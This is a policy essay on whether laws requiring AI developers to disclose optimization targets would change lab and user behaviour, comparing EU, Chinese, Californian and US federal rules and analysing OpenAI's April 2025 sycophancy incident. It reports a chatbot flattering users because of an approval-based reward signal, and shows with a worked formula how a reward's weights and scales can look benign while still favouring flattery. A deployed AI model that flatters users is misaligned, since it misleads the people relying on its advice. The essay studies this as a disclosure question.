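# Would Mandatory Disclosure of AI Optimization Targets Change What Users and Labs Do?

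## Optimization targets and how disclosure is supposed to work

An optimization target is whatever a developer measures and tries to raise or lower when it trains, tunes or selects an AI model or product. It might be the share of answers that are correct, the number of times users click a thumbs-up button, or the share of users who return the next day. Outsiders rarely see it. Several laws and proposals would require AI developers to publish their targets in some form. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung describe compelled disclosure as a tool that governments use when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. Calorie counts on American menus are one example. Disclosing AI targets is meant to help people use a chatbot more sensibly because they know what its developer is optimizing for, or to lead the developer to choose a target it is more willing to make public.

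In late April 2025, someone jokingly asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Other users' questions were serious. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that users had started to bring ChatGPT deeply personal questions. None of them could tell whether OpenAI had tuned the model to be accurate, to win their approval or to bring them back the next day. Over the next seven months, it emerged that OpenAI had tuned it for a mixture of all three.

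### Where a target can sit

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and there are at least five places to look for a target.

- The pretraining objective comes first. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts it to get better at predicting what comes next. After "The capital of France is", for instance, the adjustment makes "Paris" more likely. Most makers of language models use some version of this, so publishing it would teach a reader very little.
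- The reward signal is the score that determines, in later training, which of the model's outputs become more likely. A simple one would be a point for every thumbs-up. OpenAI combines many such signals, and their relative weighting shapes the result. (Before this stage OpenAI also has the model imitate ideal responses. Whoever picks those responses is setting a target too, though not one that anybody writes down as a number.)
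- The model specification is a document of behavioral targets, meaning statements in words of how the model should act, such as "do not flatter the user". Some labs call theirs a constitution. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company calls its own version "our formal framework for model behavior".
- The system prompt is a set of instructions that a company adds to each conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. A shop that builds an assistant on somebody else's model might write "recommend our own brand first". Changing it requires no retraining.
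- The product metric is a business measure that helps decide which version of a model or feature ships. Daily return visits are the usual example.

Strictly speaking, a developer measures and optimizes only the pretraining objective, the reward signal and the product metric. A specification or system prompt is a statement of intent. It becomes a target only when the developer scores outputs against it, as OpenAI does when it asks whether a response is in line with the Model Spec.

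The April 2025 episode involved every layer except pretraining. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy throughout. In an A/B test before launch, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, patched the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release, and began withdrawing the update the next day.

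OpenAI says it looks at "usage patterns," among other things, in A/B tests. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and that the version OpenAI shipped made users more likely to come back every day.

If a law had required OpenAI to publish only its model specification that month, the company could have complied fully with an accurate document that discouraged flattery, even though the reward signal and the product metric both favored it. Anyone drafting a duty to "disclose the target" therefore needs to specify which of these layers it covers.

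### What target disclosure leaves to other rules

Much of the argument about AI transparency concerns training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act require developers to publish summaries of that data. A summary for the April update might have listed user feedback among the sources, but it would not have shown whether a thumbs-up raised an answer's score, or by how much compared with the other factors in the score.

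Test results also differ from optimization targets, because they record how a model did on a chosen set of questions. OpenAI's results looked good in April 2025 because none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. A test does become a target, though, once the developer uses its scores to choose between versions of a model. A notice that users are talking to an AI is the easiest to distinguish from disclosure of a target, because users can't learn from it what the developer wanted from the AI's answers.

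The same confusion arose earlier over recommender systems, the software that chooses what appears in a social media feed. *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) sorts answers to the question "disclosure of what?" into documentation, data, code and research, each useful to different people. It also warns that users may see little of a type of post even when the platform gives it a high weight, because exposure also depends on how much of it people produce. Likewise, a chatbot's target is what its developer pushed for, so knowing it provides evidence about the chatbot's behavior but doesn't replace observing that behavior.

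### The action cycle

The standard account of how disclosure is supposed to change conduct comes from *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007). It compares eighteen disclosure policies and describes an "action cycle" in which users take in the information and change their choices, then disclosers notice and change their conduct. An earlier working paper, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), breaks the cycle into six links. The researchers' favorite example is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County.

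1. A government compels disclosure. The county adopted its rule in 1997.
2. New information appears. Inspectors score each restaurant on a 100-point checklist (rodent droppings cost points, and so does food served twice), and the restaurant posts an A, B or C in its window. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a notice that the company chooses between versions partly by how many users return the next day.
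3. Users perceive the information and weigh it. A diner sees the C. A chatbot user has to see the notice and also work out what return visits have to do with the advice on the screen, which is a good deal harder.
4. Users act. Diners took their money to cleaner restaurants: revenue rose for those with high grades and fell for those with a C. Chatbot users could switch products, trust the advice less or get a second opinion.
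5. The discloser perceives the change and interprets it. A restaurant manager can see empty tables and has a fair idea why they are empty.
6. The discloser responds. Early research found measurable improvements in hygiene. A lab might change its reward signal, or stop selecting versions by return visits, or reword the notice.

Fung and colleagues distinguish between a policy that has effects and one that is effective. Their example is a shopper reading the nutrition label on a packet of cookies. If she ignores the information, the label has no effect. If she switches to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, the label has had an effect but hasn't helped her heart health. The policy is effective only if her diet improves. Disclosure would likewise have an effect without being effective if a chatbot user read that one company tracks return visits and moved to a rival that flatters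 just as much and publishes less.

Any link in the chain can fail, but two are especially doubtful, and the third is one of them. People absorb new information when it is valuable to them, fits how they already make decisions, and is easy to understand. Its value depends partly on whether they have alternatives. American employers must give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but the sheets have had little impact, partly because workers find it daunting to change jobs or persuade managers to use different chemicals. The sheets are also hard to read; in one study workers understood only about 60 percent of the contents. Chatbot users can switch to a competing product more easily than workers can change jobs. But the timing is worse for them than for the diner, because they make their decisions in the middle of a conversation, when a filing on a government website doesn't help them.

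The fifth link gets less attention. A food manufacturer whose sugary cereal stops selling may blame a competitor's advertising when the cause is that shoppers have started reading labels. AI companies should do better, since they already track return visits and ratings in detail. But those metrics may be the same optimization targets being disclosed. If users come to distrust a chatbot's praise but keep returning for it, a company that tracks return visits won't detect their distrust.

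*The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) treats information being "doubly embedded", or part of the routines of both users and disclosers, as the most important condition for success. This condition is hard to meet. Of the eight American policies that Fung and colleagues examined closely, they rated only two, corporate financial reporting and the restaurant grades, as highly embedded in disclosers' decisions. The ratings are their own judgments, based on other people's evaluations, and none of the eight policies concerns AI. They are more useful for seeing where disclosure tends to fail than for estimating a new rule's chance of success. Shen and colleagues describe a similar weakness in rules on training data, an "impact gap" between what developers disclose and any real change in what they do.

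Disclosure rules also give companies less guidance than regulatory standards, which tell them what to change. Under a disclosure rule, a company has to infer what to change from what users do, and Fung and colleagues accept that this signal is ambiguous.

### Routes that do not depend on ordinary users

The "user" in the cycle doesn't have to be the person typing to the AI. Fung and colleagues count competitors, legislators, government agencies and regulators among the possible users of disclosed information. An AI disclosure rule that ordinary people ignore could therefore still work if one of these groups acts on the information.

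Mortgage lending is the best precedent. American lenders have had to disclose whom they lend to since 1975. Few borrowers look at the figures before choosing a lender, but community groups and federal regulators do. Bank executives may ignore the data in an ordinary year, but they become very sensitive to it when they want to merge with another bank, because they must then satisfy community lending requirements. The community groups act as intermediaries, meaning people or bodies that turn a disclosure into something others can act on. Journalists, researchers, auditors, rating bodies and litigants can also play this role. Regulators are a separate route by which disclosure can affect banks, because they can withhold approval for a merger.

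*One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) proposes that AI companies report the operating metrics they already use to run their businesses. Auditors and investors would do much of the checking, as they do for company accounts. This would cover product metrics directly, so reporters would need fewer interviews to learn about them. But mandatory disclosure doesn't guarantee accurate reporting, since Enron and WorldCom misreported their finances under the oldest disclosure system of this kind in the United States.

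Courts are another route. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. After the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. It is unclear whether the suit alone prompted the acknowledgment. If a company published its target, future litigants could compare it with the company's conduct.

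Business customers may make better use of disclosures than consumers do. The chemical data sheets that did little for workers were moderately useful to manufacturers choosing between suppliers. A hospital buying a chatbot for its staff is more like those manufacturers, because it has a purchasing department and can write terms into the contract.

A public commitment might also help a company's own staff argue against a change, but it wasn't enough at OpenAI. Members of its Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the April update was too eager to validate people. The company gave more weight to the performance metrics, even though its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. A duty assigned to a named person might do more. When American legislation made chief executives sign their companies' toxic pollution reports, some said it was the first time they had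 focused on the total.

Finally, a company may want to have nothing embarrassing to report. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures became public, so users had not yet reacted to them. Fung and colleagues think managers were anticipating the public's reaction. If so, disclosure can change what a company does even if nobody reads it, as long as the company has reason to fear that people will. The same fear can also make companies less open. Stray and colleagues suspect that much of social media platforms' resistance to transparency comes from a wish to avoid embarrassment. A lab with the same wish could change its target or describe it more vaguely.

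### What exactly is the question?

A drafter has to specify which behavior disclosure should change, and whose, before anyone can judge whether it works. The aim might be to get users to double-check medical advice or to get a lab to stop rewarding flattery. The lab could stop even if no user read the disclosure.

A mandate should be compared with what labs already disclose voluntarily, since they are seldom silent. In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. By January 2026, OpenAI was preparing to test advertising, which gives it a new interest in how people use the product. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) flatly denies that the company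 optimizes for time spent and doesn't mention return visits. Between the two publications, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily active users by the end of 2025. These statements don't contradict one another, since a company can bring more people back each day without lengthening any visit. The reporting also doesn't establish that the memo's goal decided which model shipped. But OpenAI chose what to mention each time, and a mandate would add whatever it required the company to disclose beyond that.

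Suppose a law makes covered developers (companies with enough users or computing power to fall under it) publish the metrics they use to choose between versions of a chatbot. A usable version of the question is roughly whether they would then ship fewer sycophantic versions than if they could choose what to publish. If so, would that be because users left, or because a reporter, a judge, a large customer or an employee read the filing?

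## What current laws and proposals require

The closest thing to a legal duty to disclose an AI model's optimization target is half a line in an annex to the European Union's AI Act. Regulators can demand this information, but the public has no right to see it. Most American proposals would require public disclosure, but they cover specifications, training data and safety testing much more fully than what a developer measures and tries to increase. These laws and proposals can be compared by which layer of the target they cover, who receives the information, which companies must provide it, who enforces the duty, and what companies may withhold.

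### Duties already in force

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation on it. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including "what the model is designed to optimise for", in the passage on design and training. The duty took effect for new models in August 2025.

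That wording should cover the pretraining objective and the reward signal, because it isn't limited to what the developer hopes the model will do. It less clearly covers the product metric. Suppose a company trains two versions of a chatbot and ships the one that brings more people back the next day. The annex item concerns the model and its training process, and the company could argue that choosing between two finished models is part of neither, so a drafter who wants that metric disclosed would have to name it.

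The annex also doesn't specify how much detail companies must give. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply, includes a form for recording the Annex XI information. The form's sample answer for this item describes a model trained first to predict the next word and then on human preference data. A regulator would have learned nothing from an answer that general about the balance of reward signals behind the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

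The form also specifies who may see each entry. This one goes to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, and to national authorities, and only when they request it. Officials who obtain the documentation must protect any trade secrets in it. Businesses that build products on the model receive other parts of the form but not this one, and the public gets a summary of the training data. The code encourages companies to consider publishing what they document but does not require it.

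A separate chapter of the code applies only to the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report that sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank competing instructions and which topics it should refuse, together with the model's system prompt. The AI Office can therefore see most layers of a chatbot's target, but the chatbot's users in the EU may see none of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. The Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

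China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to tell users when an algorithm is choosing what they see, and to publish the algorithm's basic principles, its purpose and the main way it works. Services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people must also file the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with a self-assessment. Rules from 2023 extended the filing duty to generative AI services of the same kind. But a purpose is less specific than an optimization target, so a video app could truthfully say that its algorithm helps people find videos they enjoy without disclosing that it measures enjoyment in minutes watched.

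Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring disclosure of ranking goals, because platforms must publicly explain how they assess content quality and how they use that assessment in ranking. The act covers social media, so it does not apply to standalone chatbots.

### Proposals that start from the specification

The broadest American proposal comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration. *AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026) proposes that Congress require the largest developers to publish a "system specification". It would contain their "training objectives, intended values, and behavioral targets", their policies on how the model answers different kinds of question, its known limitations, and any changes made after the first stage of training that shape its outputs.

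They worry mainly about political slant. They open with Google's Gemini image generator, which in February 2024 drew the Founding Fathers as black women, and they cite research in which 23 of 24 models leaned left across 11 political tests. They want the government to make companies disclose the political slant they choose for their models, but not to make that choice for them. A specification is a sensible place to look for slant, which may well be a written policy, but a worse place to look for flattery, which OpenAI's written policy opposed all along.

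The brief defines the system specification in two ways. Its recommendations include training objectives, and disclosing these would help with flattery because the phrase plausibly covers the reward signal. Its summary table, however, describes the specification as a document that "outlines how the model should behave", and a bill that used this definition would cover only behavioral targets. Neither definition mentions product metrics, although the brief elsewhere criticizes chatbots for optimizing for continued engagement.

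Burtell and Mahmood expect disclosure to work through markets and courts. They argue that customers who learn that a company steers its model toward a political aim can "vote with their feet", but the brief gives no evidence that they would. It is more persuasive when it suggests that child safety groups could act as intermediaries, turning technical test results into guidance for parents much as they already do with movie ratings.

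In court, a plaintiff could compare a company's safeguards with those its competitors have published and argue that the company fell below the industry norm. Burtell and Mahmood point to the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm and the company did nothing further with them, and the public found out only because his parents' lawyers obtained the records. This is a fair argument for mandatory disclosure, but the facts came out through litigation without a disclosure law, and they concerned an ignored warning rather than an optimization target.

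The comparison with industry norms also works better for safeguards than for optimization targets. If nine chatbot companies alert a human when a child mentions suicide and a tenth doesn't, the tenth will have a harder time defending itself in court. But if all ten choose between versions of their chatbots by counting return visits, disclosing this would show that the practice is normal, which is more likely to help the defendant.

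The brief's best evidence that exposure can change a specification is a leak. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, about 200 pages long, which allowed romantic or sensual conversation with children. Meta removed those passages after journalists asked about them, without users having to read the rules or customers having to leave. A duty to publish might not have had the same result, because Meta wrote the document for its own staff. A company that knows it must publish its rules may write different ones, or put the same ones in another document.

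Burtell and Mahmood leave out much that a drafter would need. They set no size threshold, name no enforcer, and mention trade secrets only as a limit on incident reports. They do suggest that federal agencies could make publication a condition of buying AI, and they want protection and possibly rewards for employees who report violations. Ball (2025), who shares their faith in the courts, had already drafted a federal transparency statute in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Its stated purposes include reinforcing the common law as a means of governing AI and establishing a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of regulation.

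Ten days after the brief came out, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Mike Lawler introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094). It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, a year to write disclosure rules, which would take effect 90 days later. The bill lists eight kinds of information the rules must cover.

The list mentions model specifications once and does not require companies to publish them. Companies would describe their efforts to align the model with a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with a similar federally approved standard, "or" with "the model specification of any covered entity". On a natural reading, a company could describe only how it follows the NIST framework. If it chose the specification instead, it would describe its efforts to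 follow that document without necessarily releasing it. Read literally, "any" would also allow a company to use a competitor's specification. The FTC might clarify this in its rules, since the bill also gives it a general mandate to improve transparency about documentation and operations.

The bill doesn't list the reward signal among its required disclosures either. Its long title refers to "training data and algorithms", and a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), includes "how the model is trained" among the disclosures. But the list in the bill has detailed entries on training data and one on computing power, and none on training methods. The closest entry to an optimization target is a description of the model's "intended purposes". Companies would also report test results,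 with attention to areas such as medicine, elections and hiring, but the bill doesn't list sycophancy as one of those areas.

The sponsors' goals partly explain this. In their release, they mention artists who can't find out whether a model was trained on their work, and people who might be denied a loan or an apartment because of a biased model. Beyer hoped the bill would help users decide whether to trust a model for a given purpose. Training data and test results are reasonable things to require for those goals, but the sponsors didn't include an item that would tell users what a chatbot's maker was optimizing for.

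H.R. 8094 does more to make the disclosures easy to use. Companies would post the public information on their websites in a "consumer-friendly" format for users, and the FTC would gather much the same information in one place, in a machine-readable format, for researchers and other intermediaries. A company could also comply by putting the information in a longer document such as a system card, the report on testing and safety that many labs already issue with a new model. That would save the labs work but make the information somewhat harder for ordinary readers to use.

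A company would fall under the bill if its model met any one of four tests:

- The model performs well at tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health, consumer protection or civil rights, or could do so after easy modification.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users, counting people who reach it through another company's product.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month.
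- The developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The second test matters most for flattery, because a modest model with a huge audience can flatter many people. The bill also covers nonprofits. It exempts "fully open-source" models but never defines the term, and many of the models people download have published weights but unpublished training data. The FTC would have to decide whether those qualify for the exemption.

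Companies could redact information to protect security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law, and they would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction. Protecting trade secrets is not a listed reason. The FTC could keep "sensitive" submissions off public display, which might give trade secrets the same protection, but a company with a valuable reward signal would surely want an explicit exemption.

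The FTC would treat violations as it treats breaches of its existing rules on unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the bill creates no new penalties. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, the industry group TechNet supported federal transparency rules in general. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thought companies might welcome a national standard but be wary of the FTC writing it while critics accuse the agency of politicization. That worry would be greater if companies had to disclose a model's values than if they had to disclose its training data, because an agency that decides whether a company has adequately described its political neutrality has some room to punish companies whose politics it dislikes.

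The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. As of June, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, listed no later action.

### Safety disclosure is a different subject

Most of the legislative effort in 2026 went into requiring developers to disclose risks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the template. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers must also publish a short report with each new model, including the model's intended uses. The strictest requirements apply to companies that train with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They may withhold trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety.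 The state's attorney general enforces the law.

A company could comply with California's SB 53 without disclosing whether it optimizes its models for thumbs-up clicks or return visits. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so flattery by a model doesn't qualify. AB 2013, the state's law on training data, doesn't require companies to disclose optimization targets either.

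The main Senate disclosure bill seems similar. Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two from each party, unveiled it in late September 2026, and the FTC would enforce it against "certain AI companies", according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). A release from Britt, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act. *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation* (Walter, 2026) reports that it covers user data, safeguards and risks. A duty to disclose how a company uses people's data might reveal that it trains on their ratings, but finding out how those ratings affect the model would take a further question.

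In an earlier letter, published by the Office of Sen. Britt, the same four senators called system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". The comparison shows that they are interested in the finished product, which is what both system cards and nutrition labels describe. A system card can include a test for sycophancy, which may be more useful to a customer than the reward signal that caused the sycophancy. But the customer learns only about behavior that somebody thought to test, and OpenAI's tests in April 2025 didn't include sycophancy.

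In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with a section on transparency in frontier AI, the most capable models. The draft would require independent safety audits and incident reports, and it would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The two later introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In October Anthropic proposed a federal law with similar requirements for testing, public findings, independent evaluation and security, according to a spokesperson's summary in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026).

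A state law about reward signals is hard to describe as anything other than a law about model development, so a three-year federal ban on such state laws could block it even though Congress had put nothing in its place. A state requirement to disclose product metrics might survive, on the argument that it regulates how a company runs a consumer service.

None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

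### Company accounts or a short label

The proposal that most directly addresses the product metric comes from Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, and Ilan Strauss, an economist, rather than from a bill. They run the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American research organization. Their plan for reporting operating metrics is modeled on accounting, whose standards grew out of the books that businesses kept for their own use. They want AI standards to grow out of operating practice in a similar way.

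Regular reporting would make omissions and changes easier to spot than one-time descriptions do. OpenAI could mention return visits in one statement and omit them from the next because no rule required it to cover the same topics each time. If a standard report had a line for daily return visits, readers could easily notice a blank and follow changes from quarter to quarter. But a company can report that return visits rose by 5 percent without disclosing that it picks models to increase them, and only the second disclosure would reveal an optimization target. O'Reilly and Strauss offer a principle, so anyone drafting a rule would still have to decide which companies report, which metrics they report and who checks the reports.

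At the other extreme, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) favors a short "model facts" label listing basics such as a model's developer, release date, training data period, intended uses and supported languages. The firm has a large stake in the outcome because it invests in AI companies. It argues that heavier duties favor large companies, which can afford compliance departments, over the startups it calls "Little Tech". The label contains no optimization target, unless a line on intended uses counts as one.

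The argument about burdens is a good one against long audits and detailed inventories of training data, but it is weaker against disclosing a target, because even a company of five people knows what it told its model to maximize. Writing that down might take an afternoon. A small company could reasonably fear that competitors will copy the method or that somebody will sue over the wording, and a shorter disclosure wouldn't reduce those risks. Thresholds can help, but the number of users doesn't measure a company's size, since a tiny company can have a chatbot with 10 million users. H.R. 8094 deals with this by giving small and new businesses three months without penalties after they first come under the rules, along with a template and technical help from the FTC.

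A bill in Congress, the READ AI Models Act, would have NIST develop a standard "nutrition label" for models that companies could choose to adopt, according to the Office of Rep. McBride's *McBride Introduces Bipartisan READ AI Models Act*. Representative Sarah McBride says it would help smaller teams, including schools and government agencies, that lack the staff to compile or obtain such information. Because the label would be voluntary, it may well spread mainly among companies with nothing embarrassing to disclose.

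### What labs already publish

OpenAI has published its Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a constitution that describes how its model, Claude, should think and behave. Burtell and Mahmood wrote in March 2026 that most companies published no such document. They also complained that the existing documents lack the detail needed to check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Companies disclose a little more about system prompts. Anthropic publishes those for its Claude apps, and xAI began to publish those for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorized change to the prompt made Grok bring up a racial conspiracy theory in unrelated conversations.

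On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

That may be a sensible way to direct a model, but it makes the document less useful to an outsider. A reader can check an answer against "do not flatter the user", but it is much harder to tell when a model has failed to show care. Both versions would have satisfied a law that only required publication of "the model specification", because the company decides how specific its specification is. Burtell and Mahmood's proposal would do somewhat better, since it also requires policies for particular categories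 of content.

Labs have disclosed far less about the layers they measure. No major developer routinely publishes the weights in its reward signal or the metrics it uses to decide which version to ship. Among the texts compared below, only the EU's clearly covers the reward signal by law, and only O'Reilly and Strauss's proposal centers on the product metric.

| Text and status in December 2026 | What it reaches | Who receives it | Who is covered | Who enforces | What companies may withhold |
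|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI (in force) | Pretraining objective and reward signal; product metric doubtful | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Developers of general-purpose models, with an open-source exemption | European Commission | Everything, from the public |
| China's algorithm rules (in force) | Statement of purpose | Public; regulator gets a fuller filing | Recommendation services; filing for those that can sway opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Numerical targets and weights |
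| California SB 53 (in force) | Safety practices and intended uses | Public; state receives incident reports | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | State attorney general | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
| Burtell and Mahmood (think-tank proposal) | Behavioral targets and training objectives | Public | "Largest" developers | Left open | Trade secrets in incident reports |
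| H.R. 8094 (in House committee) | Intended purposes; specification as one alternative | Public and FTC | Any of four tests, including 10 million monthly users or 10^26 operations | FTC | Security-sensitive details, with reasons |
| AI Systems Transparency Act (introduced in Senate) | User data, safeguards and risks | Public | Certain AI companies | FTC | – |
| O'Reilly and Strauss (research proposal) | Product metrics | Public, investors and auditors | Left open | Left open | Left open |
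| a16z label (industry proposal) | Basic facts and intended uses | Public | Developers of base models | Left open | Anything beyond the basics |

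## Choosing what to disclose and to whom

A rule that covers the reward signal must also specify how precisely a company has to describe it. A company can accurately list everything it rewards and still leave readers unable to predict how its chatbot will behave.

### What naming a target leaves out

In reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses the reward signal, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a model trained on the score alone can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. A common way to write the whole objective is:

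objective = expected reward − β × drift

Expected reward is the average score of the model's answers. Drift measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from where they started (the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if nothing has moved). The developer picks β, which sets the price of drifting. The reward is often a weighted sum of parts:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

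Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used such a penalty in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's May 2025 account of how it trains ChatGPT mentions weighted signals but no penalty, so the current formula may differ.

Take an invented case with two parts, helpfulness and user approval, each scored from 0 to 1. Someone asks whether to put their savings into a café. Answer A goes through the costs and advises against it. It scores 0.9 on helpfulness but only 0.5 on approval, because nobody enjoys reading it. Answer B is warm and encouraging, and scores 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.95 on approval. If approval has weight w and helpfulness has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

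- Answer A (frank): 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.9 − 0.4w
- Answer B (flattering): 0.6(1 − w) + 0.95w = 0.6 + 0.35w

The totals are equal at w = 0.4. The frank answer has the higher total below that, and the flattering one does above it. A company with w at 0.3 and a company with w at 0.5 could both truthfully announce, "We optimize for helpfulness and user approval."

Requiring companies to publish the weights would reveal little unless they also published the scale of the score each weight multiplies. Suppose a company records approval out of 10 instead of out of 1, so the two answers get 5 and 9.5. That lowers the crossover to 0.0625. The company could then put a weight of 0.1 on approval, announce that helpfulness has 90 percent of the weight, and still train a model to flatter.

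The strength of the drift penalty, β, also affects how often the trained model flatters. On the original scale with w at 0.5, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.075. If training reaches the objective's optimum, it multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.075/β). If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the trained model flatters about 68 percent of the time with β at 0.1 and more than 99.9 percent of the time with β at 0.01, even though w is the same.

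So a full technical disclosure needs the weights, the scales and β, but a reader who only wants to know whether the chatbot flatters users would be better served by a plain statement of the trade-off. At w = 0.4, for instance, the company will give up two points of helpfulness to gain three of approval. A company could also report how its model's answers changed when it was trained without the approval part. That takes extra training runs, but OpenAI says it often tests many small training changes separately before combining them, so some of these comparisons may already exist.

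### The April 2025 update in OpenAI's own words

OpenAI explained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, twice within four days. The two explanations differ a good deal in what readers could learn from them.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on April 29, the day after the company began withdrawing the update. OpenAI wrote that it had been trying to make the model's personality feel more intuitive and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a routine part of training, but did not mention that this update had added a new reward signal.

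OpenAI disclosed that fact on May 2, when it said the new signal and several other changes had weakened its main reward signal. Some of those other changes were meant to make better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Adding a new signal to a reward can weaken the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. If a reward has one signal with a weight of 1 and the developer adds another with a weight of 0.5, the first signal's share of the total weight falls to two thirds. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights. It also reported that the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A description of the reward wouldn't include memory.

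The update went through four kinds of checks, and each missed the problem for its own reason:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and generally looked good. OpenAI had research under way on problems related to sycophancy, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made it part of release testing.
- Safety tests mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might do with the model. A flattered user isn't malicious.
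- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.
- An A/B test on a small share of users looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These came out well.

The A/B test was the least likely of the four to catch the fault, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, the same error gets into both the training and the test. OpenAI later said it had made "the wrong call" in trusting the users over its uneasy testers.

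OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behavior problems block a launch even when the A/B results looked good, and publish known limitations with each incremental update. It admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the April update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail.

OpenAI's two explanations still left out some important things. The company described the version it restored as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would lose gains in math, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hinted at the earlier problem when he posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Someone who read only the two explanations could reasonably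 have thought the problem was over.

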